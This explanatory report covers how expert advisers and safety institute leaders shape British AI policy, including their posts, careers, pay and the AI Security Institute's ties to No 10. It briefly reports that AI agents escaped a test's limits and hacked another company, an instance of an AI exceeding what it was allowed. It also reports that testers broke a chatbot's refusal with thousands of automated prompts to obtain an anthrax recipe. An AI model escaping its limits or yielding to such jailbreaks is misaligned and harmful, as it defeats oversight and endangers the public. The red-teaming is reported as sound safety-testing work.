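# Expert advisers and safety institute leaders inside government: how they shape national policy on advanced AI

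## Who advises a head of government on advanced AI, and what can each post do?

Several national governments employ technical specialists to advise the head of government on what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how the state should respond. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models, such as the newest systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these specialists work in the leader's own office. Others run a safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) earlier in 2026, but by the end of November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according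 to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. A 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express listed similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

Most safety institutes cannot give orders, so a test result has no effect until someone with authority hears it, believes it and acts on it. Much therefore depends on who passes the results from the testers to the head of government.

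### What a safety institute does

The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers measure ability by setting the model a task and seeing how far it gets. One of AISI's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from the leading American developers Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

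AISI tests a model's safeguards by trying to break them. In one session described by the New York Times, four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

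The government's founding announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the job of testing models before and after release. The timing matters because a developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back before release. But testing at that stage requires pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model the public cannot yet use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. However, The Indian Express reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

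### Why governments want experts inside

Every ministry asks developers, to some extent, what their models can do, but the companies hold most of the evidence and also sell the product. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, argued for state testing by saying that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every five months means more than fivefold growth in a year, so a minister working from last year's briefing would have a badly wrong picture, however good the briefing was at the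 time.

Someone then has to judge the evidence, and few people in government can. AISI has roughly 100 employees. It pays those below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Expertise is scarcer elsewhere in government. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Politico's Andrew McDonald jokingly calling the AI minister the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". A leader who cannot assess a technical claim has the difficult task of deciding whom to trust.

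Experts inside government can also read secret material and sit in on decisions, which academics and consultants usually cannot do. But government experts still depend on AI companies, which decide whether to give them access to models before deployment.

### Five kinds of post

An adviser tells someone with authority what is true and what they might do about it. The person with authority decides and is accountable for the decision. Carrying it out takes staff and money. The AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up at the centre of British government in July 2026, comes close to having different people to advise, decide and carry out decisions. Patrick Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Ollie Ilott, a director general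 (one of the most senior civil service grades), leads its officials (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

A **personal adviser** is an expert who advises the head of government directly and has no department to run. The post's strength is access to the leader. Jade Leung, Keir Starmer's AI adviser from August 2025, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary and split her week between No 10 and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

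A **government chief scientific adviser** covers all of science, so they have to divide their attention between AI and other subjects such as epidemics and energy supply. The post belongs to the permanent civil service and is more independent of the current leader. Vallance held it in Britain from 2018 to 2023, under four prime ministers.

An **institute leader** may hold any of four posts. The chair, who is often part-time, sets direction and speaks for the institute to ministers and company heads. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired AISI from the start. The director runs the institute, answers for its staff and budget, and controls who receives its findings. A chief technology officer builds the testing teams and tools, and a chief scientist judges whether the results are sound. Press reports sometimes call any of them the institute's head, but normally only the director is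 in charge of the organisation.

A **minister** makes decisions within limits set by law and the cabinet, and has to explain those decisions to the legislature. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked another company. She gave him two weeks to answer and said she intended to publish his reply. A **czar** is an informal title for someone whom a leader asks to coordinate policy across departments. Czars usually have little authority beyond the leader's backing, so their power lasts as long as colleagues believe the leader supports them.

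Members of an **outside council** keep their jobs elsewhere and meet to give advice. AISI inherited an external advisory board of this kind at its founding, with members from national security and computer science. An **envoy** is one person who represents the leader to other governments or to industry, and may deliver warnings abroad as well as report them back to the leader.

The table gives the usual pattern, mostly from British practice. Individual appointments depart from it.

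| Post | Who appoints | Reports to | Staff or money | Advice published? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal adviser | Head of government | Head of government, sometimes a minister too | Little or none | Rarely | Resignation, or the leader's departure or change of mind |
| Government chief scientific adviser | Government, through civil service recruitment | Head of government and cabinet | A small science office | Often | End of a fixed term |
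| Institute chair | Head of government or minister | Head of government or minister | No direct command | Sometimes | End of term, or a minister's decision |
| Institute director | Civil service, with ministers' agreement | Senior officials and the responsible minister | Testers, computing power and a budget | In part | End of contract, or closure of the institute |
| Chief technology officer or chief scientist | The institute | Director | Technical or research teams | In part, as research | End of contract, or closure of the institute |
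| Minister | Head of government | Head of government and legislature | A department or a share of one | Decisions, yes; the advice behind them, seldom | Reshuffle, resignation or fall of the government |
| Czar | Head of government | Head of government | Usually a small office | Rarely | The leader's decision |
| Outside council | Head of government or minister | Whoever appointed it | At most a secretariat | Often | End of its mandate |
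| Envoy | Head of government or minister | Whoever appointed them | A few staff | Rarely | End of the mission, or a new government |

### Special advisers and expert advisers

British readers may take "the prime minister's AI adviser" to mean a special adviser, which is a legal category. Special advisers are political appointees. A minister selects them and the prime minister must approve the choice, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. They are temporary civil servants but are exempt from the duties of objectivity and impartiality that bind other civil servants.

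Special advisers and officials can both be experts, but the terms of their jobs differ. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) explicitly allows special advisers to give expert advice as specialists. They may also help with party business that would be improper for an official, but they may not authorise public spending, manage civil servants other than fellow special advisers, or use any legal power of the state. They may comment on the advice that officials prepare for ministers but may not "suppress or supplant" it.

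Their jobs are also tied to one politician. Under the Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2026), employment ends automatically, without notice, when the appointing minister leaves that office, and at the latest on the day after a general election. Starmer left office on 20 July 2026, but Leung remained the prime minister's adviser until the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Either she did not hold a special adviser's contract or Burnham gave her a new one. The notice of her appointment listed her reporting lines but did not mention a term, a budget or whether anyone would publish her advice.

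### An invented example: one finding on its way to the top

In this invented case, a developer gives a national safety institute access to a new model three weeks before its planned release. On the fourth day, the model breaks into a well-defended test network and takes control of it without human help in three out of ten runs. The country has all five kinds of post.

The chief scientist hears first and asks whether the testers gave the model hints and whether a real company's defenders would have noticed. A second round of tests takes five days, and the chief technology officer has to take engineers off another project to run it. The delay is worthwhile because a false alarm would make the next warning easier to ignore, but it uses more than a quarter of the time left before release.

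The result holds. The director now chooses whom to tell and starts with the developer, who replies that the public version will refuse requests of this kind. It may be true both that the model can carry out the attack and that the product will refuse to, but AISI's real experience of breaking safeguards within hours is a good reason to keep the two claims separate. However, when officials cut the twelve-page report to two paragraphs, they merge the claims into "risk identified and mitigated". Nobody has lied, but the head of government will conclude that the problem is over.

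The director also informs the security agencies, which classify the technical detail as secret. Most members of the outside council have no clearance, so the council can no longer take part. A new special adviser might also be excluded, because the British model contract allows four months from the start of the job for clearance to be granted. The envoy could alert allied governments, but only if someone briefs the envoy.

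Next the paper goes to the minister, who has no legal power to stop the release and is trying to win a new data centre from the same developer. The minister telephones the company, gets a promise of extra monitoring and considers the matter settled. The finding may well go no further, since part of a minister's job is to handle matters without involving the leader, which is usually helpful. Meanwhile, a special adviser has also read the paper. In Britain, the code would not let the adviser rewrite it, but the adviser could suggest holding it until after the investment summit, which would delay it another week without changing the text.

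The personal adviser can bypass all this. A friend at the institute mentions the result, the adviser reads the full report that evening, and the next morning the head of government has one page on what the model did, how sure the testers are and what the government could still do before release. This is the fastest route, but it depends on one person. It is unavailable when the post is empty, and Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. If the adviser misreads the result, probably nobody else in the room will notice. An adviser who also helps to lead the institute, as Leung did, will hear sooner, but the head of government then gets the finding and the assessment of it from the same person.

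The chief scientific adviser's role is to check the test results, and the office can bring in scientists who had no part in the tests. These scientists need clearance, access to the model and perhaps two weeks, so they give their opinion after the release, and it is mainly useful for the next model.

The head of government receives the page in a folder that also covers a hospital strike and a by-election, and must then decide how to respond. They can ring the developer's chief executive and ask for a delay, order government departments to strengthen their defences, make the finding public, or do nothing.

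A real warning moved much faster in November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from AISI's two directors, is dated 29 November. Its main claim was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read its conclusion to a committee of MPs, and AISI published the letter that afternoon at his request. Burnham repeated the directors' qualification, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

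The letter's subject and timing helped it. It gave a judgement about a trend rather than a single unreleased product, so it did not threaten any developer's launch date. It also arrived days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced some government services offline. Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had played a part in the attack. AISI's measurements had supported the same judgement since February, but the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week, said AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd, writing in the same week, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's attention.

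## How do technical experts come to hold these posts?

The two directors who wrote to Burnham in November 2026 count as government experts on AI, but neither came to government from AI research. Henry de Zoete had been a political adviser and had founded a company that switched customers to cheaper energy deals. Nate Burnikell had joined the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds. The staff whose test results they relied on, who also count as government experts on AI, came mostly from AI companies and research labs.

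### Careers before office

Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford were technology investors. Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into AISI, in June 2023. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people before they have started a company, and became Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. According to *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*, his job was to help ministers carry out a plan to grow the British AI industry and spread the use of AI. An investor's experience is more useful for that work than for judging whether a model is dangerous. Sriram Krishnan moved from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to the White House to help shape President Trump's AI policy.

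Jade Leung had worked on AI policy for years before she joined the government. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of an Oxford research institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Her publications listed there include *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on the kind of testing she later helped to run. She has a doctorate in AI governance and worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She joined the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer the following spring, as the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported at the time, although Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, wrote that she left OpenAI to take that position. When Starmer appointed her as his AI adviser in August 2025, officials had been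 able to watch her work for nearly two years.

Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director from autumn 2025 to August 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions running an AI research lab and leading during major terrorist incidents. An intelligence officer arrives with clearance and contacts in the security agencies, but outsiders can check very little of the officer's past work.

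De Zoete, who replaced Beaumont, had worked in both politics and business. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In between, his start-up, Look After My Bills, went through the Californian training programme Y Combinator. As the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024, he led the work on setting up the institute he now directs.

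Researchers often come to these posts from outside academia. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, after working at the film studio Pixar earlier in his career. Paul Christiano was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and was head of safety at the American institute from 2024 to 2026, a post that Christiano and Wiblin describe in the introduction to his recent lectures. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, but he joined AISI's advisory board rather than its staff. Chris Summerfield, who became a research director in 2024, had been a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

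Others were already officials. Ollie Ilott had negotiated over Brexit, set up the government's COVID strategy team and run the prime minister's private office, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. He became the taskforce's director in 2023. He knows how to get the government to do things, which the scientists usually have to learn.

The table groups twelve of these people by where they worked before taking the post. The sample is hand-picked and mostly British, so it cannot show what share of all such posts is held by people from each background.

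| Previous employer | Office-holders and the posts they took |
|---|---|
| Investment firm | Ian Hogarth (AISI chair); Matt Clifford (prime minister's adviser); Sriram Krishnan (White House adviser) |
| AI company | Jade Leung (AISI, then prime minister's adviser); Geoffrey Irving (AISI research director, later chief scientist) |
| Non-profit research group | Paul Christiano (head of safety, US institute) |
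| University | Chris Summerfield (AISI research director); Yoshua Bengio (AISI advisory board); Henry de Zoete (AISI director) |
| Intelligence agency | Adam Beaumont (AISI interim director) |
| Elsewhere in central government | Ollie Ilott (taskforce director); Nate Burnikell (taskforce head of safety, now an AISI director) |

Listing people by their most recent employer can give a misleading picture of their careers. De Zoete appears under universities because he had a fellowship at Oxford after leaving No 10, and Christiano's row doesn't show his four years at OpenAI. Three of the twelve, Leung, Irving and Christiano, have worked at OpenAI.

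### How governments pick them

Leaders tend to fill the posts closest to them by invitation. Trump "tapped" Krishnan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. An invitation is quick, and it suits a job that is of little use without the leader's trust. It also lets the leader decide what kind of expertise counts. The adviser Burnham was seeking in October 2026 would cover AI's effect on jobs, especially for new graduates, as well as frontier AI and public services, according to EconoTimes. An economist might suit that role better than someone who tests models.

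Promotion from within is also common. Leung rose this way twice, first to chief technology officer and then to prime minister's adviser. Burnikell is an even clearer case. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the taskforce before AISI existed and later led its research and evaluation teams. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) obscured this history by reporting that he would join AISI as chief strategy officer after working in the technology department.

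The people who test models usually get their jobs through open competition. In September 2026 AISI advertised for researchers to join the team that tries to break models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* lists six possible hiring stages, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a final conversation with senior leaders. Anyone could read the criteria and apply. By contrast, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had been in the post for about a month before the public learned of it, and that AISI confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked. There may have been good reasons for choosing him, but outsiders could not compare him with other candidates.

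AISI takes some staff on secondment, which means they work for the government for a time and then return to their original employer. It hires others on consulting contracts. Institutes also lend people to each other. Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, and ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports a similar British agreement with Australia's new institute. Some academics divide their time between government and other posts. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director in 2023 while keeping his post at Oxford, and Leung's new part-time roles at AISI and the AI Taskforce leave time for a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

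### What the law allows

The UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this. The AI Security Institute states in one research job advert that its selection follows the Commission's rules.

The law allows several exceptions. Special advisers need no competition, and departments can make temporary appointments or bring in secondees without one, normally for up to two years. Ministers can also appoint outside advisers and chairs directly, usually for part-time work. A government can therefore appoint almost any expert quickly, but someone on a temporary contract may have to win a competition to stay. The official notice of Leung's appointment as the prime minister's adviser did not mention a competition.

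In the United States, the president can appoint White House staff without the competitive process that covers most federal jobs. A specialist can also serve as a "special government employee", a status meant for people who work no more than 130 days in any 365, and keep an outside job, subject to ethics rules. David Sacks became the White House AI and crypto czar on these terms. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act for two years, with a possible extension of two more. That law does not cover ordinary companies, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not use it to borrow a researcher from OpenAI or Google. The legal limit may matter less than politics or personal choice, however. Chris Fall left as head of CAISI after three months, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins,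 2026).

Security clearance can exclude people whom the hiring rules would admit. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American. But according to the institute's *Careers* page, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material, usually requires ten or more. It is also "largely restricted to UK nationals", according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an AISI advert for work on chemical and biological risks. A foreign researcher could therefore join the institute but be unable to work on some of its most sensitive problems. The United States is stricter in one respect, since it generally gives security clearances only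 to its own citizens.

### Pay, and what makes up for it

AISI's 2026 pay scale for technical staff runs from £65,000 to £145,000. The ordinary civil service could not offer £145,000, so the institute adds a technical allowance to the normal salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

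AISI pays well by the standards of public research. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post requiring Developed Vetting at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's lowest technical salary is at least £13,500 higher, although one advert is weak evidence for a comparison. AISI's top salary of £145,000, about $195,000, is also close to the maximum on the standard US federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in 2025.

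AI companies pay much more than AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, reports that AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but does not say how many years these covered or how much of their value was in shares. A $2 million package would be worth about ten times AISI's top salary if it covered one year, or about two and a half times as much a year if it covered four. Companies made these offers to people they particularly wanted, so the gap for an average researcher is probably smaller.

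Hogarth gave up more in investments than in salary. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. He told the New York Times that the choice had been "expensive" but right.

Professional benefits partly make up for the lower pay. AISI gives researchers access to several companies' models before release, which an employee at one developer would rarely get, along with a lot of computing power and freedom from pressure to ship a product. Some staff also describe the job as a "tour of duty", which implies that the pay cut is temporary. Government experience need not harm a later career in industry. Clifford, for example, had joined Anthropic by September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford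 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Others join mainly for the work itself. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that too few senior researchers were helping governments coordinate a response. He had also felt uneasy doing safety work inside companies, because it could speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He asked many people whether he should join, and all but one said yes. His account is a recruitment pitch, but it gives a plausible reason for accepting less money. It also suggests that low pay affects who applies, because people who already think advanced AI is dangerous have more reason to accept a pay cut than equally able people who do not.

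### Is the pool really tiny?

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to take the job. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) credited him with helping to create the institute. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the second progress report said the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and attributed this to the prestige and learning opportunities at AI companies as well as the pay.

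However, the number of technical experts rose quickly once the government made an effort to hire them. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its research team had 50 years of combined experience after 11 weeks and 150 years by its second report later in 2023. Combined experience can exaggerate a team's growth, since one veteran professor can add more years than several full-time engineers, but headcount also rose. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and there were more than 30 by that spring. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute claimed more than 100 technical staff on its *About* page, which suggests that the New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees was too low. The pool of candidates must be larger than a few dozen, since a government that offers several times less than its competitors could not have hired so many people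 from a pool that small.

In the senior posts, however, the same people keep reappearing. Ilott went from Sunak's private office to the taskforce Sunak had created. De Zoete helped to set up AISI from No 10 and came back two years later to run it. Christiano was on the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and joined the American institute the next year. Some of the taskforce's first researchers, Computer Weekly reported, came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, all small organisations where many people know one another. GovAI, which Leung helped to found, ran programmes in both London and Washington in 2025. Programmes like these bring in more candidates, but the newcomers get to know many of the same people.

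These overlaps do not prove that personal networks decide who gets the job, because even a perfectly open competition would keep selecting the same people if only a few understood the subject. The appointments that did not require rare technical knowledge are better evidence. Ilott, Burnikell and de Zoete are not machine-learning researchers, but between them they have directed AISI or its predecessor for most of its existence. A shortage of machine-learning researchers cannot explain why those jobs went to people whom No 10 or the institute already knew. Britain has many capable senior officials and former founders, and some of them could presumably have learned enough about AI to do the work.

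Choosing familiar people can be reasonable. The taskforce had less than five months between Hogarth's arrival and the Bletchley summit, and a full competition for a senior post could have used up much of that time. Trust also matters more in these jobs than in most, because a prime minister who doubts the adviser will ignore the advice. But these arguments are weaker in 2026, when AISI is three years old and has a regular recruitment process, than they were for a new team working to a deadline. The shortage of people who can test advanced models and will accept government pay is real, though it has eased. The shortage of people who can lead an institute or brief a prime minister seems at least partly self-inflicted, since governments have mostly searched among people they know. Burnham could easily test this in his search for a new adviser by advertising the post openly and publishing how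 many applicants met the requirements.

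## How did Britain link the Prime Minister's adviser to its safety institute?

When Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, he reported to both Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary. The government promised him an initial £100 million and the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind Britain's COVID vaccination programme, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Over the next three years, the link between the prime minister and the people who test AI models took several forms. The table shows who advised the prime minister on AI from No 10 and what that adviser did at the institute that grew out of the taskforce.

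| Period | Prime minister | AI adviser | Adviser's tie to the institute | Institute's director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Sunak | Henry de Zoete | Led the work of setting it up | Ollie Ilott |
| January to July 2025 | Starmer | Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of its advisory board | Ilott |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | Starmer | Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim) from autumn 2025 |

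### The taskforce's line to Sunak

Hogarth had access to Sunak, but the taskforce still answered to its department. The closest thing to published terms of reference is probably a background note at the end of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023. According to the note, the team was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending and whose ministers answered for it in Parliament. The Treasury applied its usual controls. Hogarth could take a warning straight to the prime minister, but his money still came through DSIT, so "delegated authority" seems to overstate his power.

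Sunak had other links to the team. No 10's data science team helped to supply its computing power, and three people could tell him about the tests: the chair, who reported to him; Ilott, a director who had recently worked in his private office; and de Zoete, his own adviser. None of them ran the tests, so each would be relaying other people's technical judgement.

The taskforce also had an outside advisory board, but three of its first seven members held senior national security jobs in government: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano brought expertise in AI research. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Clifford was vice-chair, and was also helping to represent Sunak in preparations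 for that autumn's AI safety summit. The security officials could presumably take a finding to their own agencies without waiting for DSIT. The board's influence is hard to judge, because the progress report gave only the members' names and backgrounds, not the board's duties or how often it would meet.

### A permanent institute without legal powers

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and divided its work. The institute kept the safety research and testing. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that DSIT kept the search for new uses of AI in public services and the job of strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Starmer later had an adviser for opportunities and an institute for risks, but Sunak's government had already separated the two kinds of work inside the department.

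The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. Under the same paper, the institute would not be a regulator, decide what regulation should be, certify any model as safe, or be responsible for decisions about release. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

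Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, repeated the point about regulation to a House of Lords committee the same day. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, also said that some national security tests could have legal consequences for a private company, a reason for state testing that the founding paper left out.

Ministers set all this out in a policy paper presented to Parliament, rather than in an act. When AISI began, therefore, no law established it or set its duties, and a minister could change or close it without new legislation. The UK government promised to fund AISI at the 2024–25 rate every year until the end of the decade, but only if AISI could show it still needed the money.

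The founding paper did not mention Hogarth's direct line to the prime minister, so it is certain only for the taskforce. The government planned to recruit a chief executive, but Ilott continued as director, and the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team*, a web page that predates the institute's 2025 name change, lists no chief executive.

AISI has since grown large for a body of its kind. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, at least half of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. According to its website, it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

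Other published figures for AISI's funding measure different things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI in the multi-year settlement of June 2025. The Indian Express gave a total of £360 million but didn't say what period it covered. At £66 million a year, that would last about five and a half years. The same report put the American institute's 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget.

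This money gave AISI no legal power. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even if AISI had found the problem before release, it could only have asked xAI to fix it. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

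### Opportunities in No 10, risks at AISI

Starmer took office in July 2024, and within weeks Clifford was leading a review of how Britain could benefit from AI. The review produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and on 13 January 2025 Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser to help carry it out. When an MP asked whether Clifford was a direct ministerial appointment or an unpaid special adviser, Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, answered for DSIT that the government had appointed him directly and that the role was unpaid. His one-year term was to end on 12 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025).

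Clifford was to advise on attracting entrepreneurs and strengthening Britain's own AI capability, and to act as an ambassador to the leading AI companies. His brief, in *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*, did not mention testing or risk. Starmer's government therefore had an adviser close to the prime minister working on growth, and AISI working on dangers from within DSIT. If AISI found that a company's model was dangerous, it would have to report this up through the department, while Clifford had the job of winning that company's investment. This could have biased the advice Starmer heard, but that is an inference from the job descriptions.

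The separation was incomplete, and Clifford was still vice-chair of AISI's advisory board. According to his terms of appointment, DSIT did not expect this to conflict with his new job. He reported to both Starmer and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. AISI was part of Kyle's department, so Kyle was responsible for both promoting AI and testing it.

On 14 February 2025, a month after Clifford's appointment, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an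 agreement between DSIT and Anthropic, whose models DSIT's own institute tested, to explore how Claude models could improve public services.

Kyle said that AISI's work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. Neither statement fits the 2023 founding paper very well. It listed bias and discrimination among the effects that AISI would test for, and put both safety and security within its scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, said it was disappointed by the change, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raised a different objection, warning that advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security if armed forces and security agencies use them.

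But the change was narrower than the new name suggested. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves or from people misusing them. In 2026 AISI was still studying whether people can keep control of AI systems and how those systems could influence people's views.

The letter also shows that AISI's testers take instructions from ministers, though they may be independent of the companies. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether open or closed.

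Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July for family reasons. In Capacity's *Starmer’s AI adviser exits after 6 months* (2025), he described his work on the plan and its delivery as a year-long "tour of duty". Some reports, including Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, give June as his departure date, probably through confusion with the announcement. Markson confirmed the July date after Clifford had left. Clifford had more than five months of his term left, and Starmer had not named a successor when Clifford announced his exit. Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, said the exit exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is", according to The Stack's *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down*.

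### One person in two places

Starmer appointed Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, to the post on 15 August 2025. Leung reported to Starmer and Kyle but kept the AISI job. De Zoete and Clifford had also had ties to the institute, but Leung was the first of the three to advise the prime minister while holding a senior staff job there.

Her brief was also broader than Clifford's. She was to help Britain gain the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. But the notice gave more space to benefits and economic growth, and did not mention risk. Although Leung specialised in the dangers of AI, the government still described the job mostly in Clifford's terms.

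The clearest advantage of Leung's double post was speed. She could hear a test result from her own engineers at AISI and tell Starmer the same day. Otherwise, the result would pass from AISI's director to a director general at DSIT (Ilott, from autumn 2025), then to the permanent secretary, the technology secretary and the prime minister.

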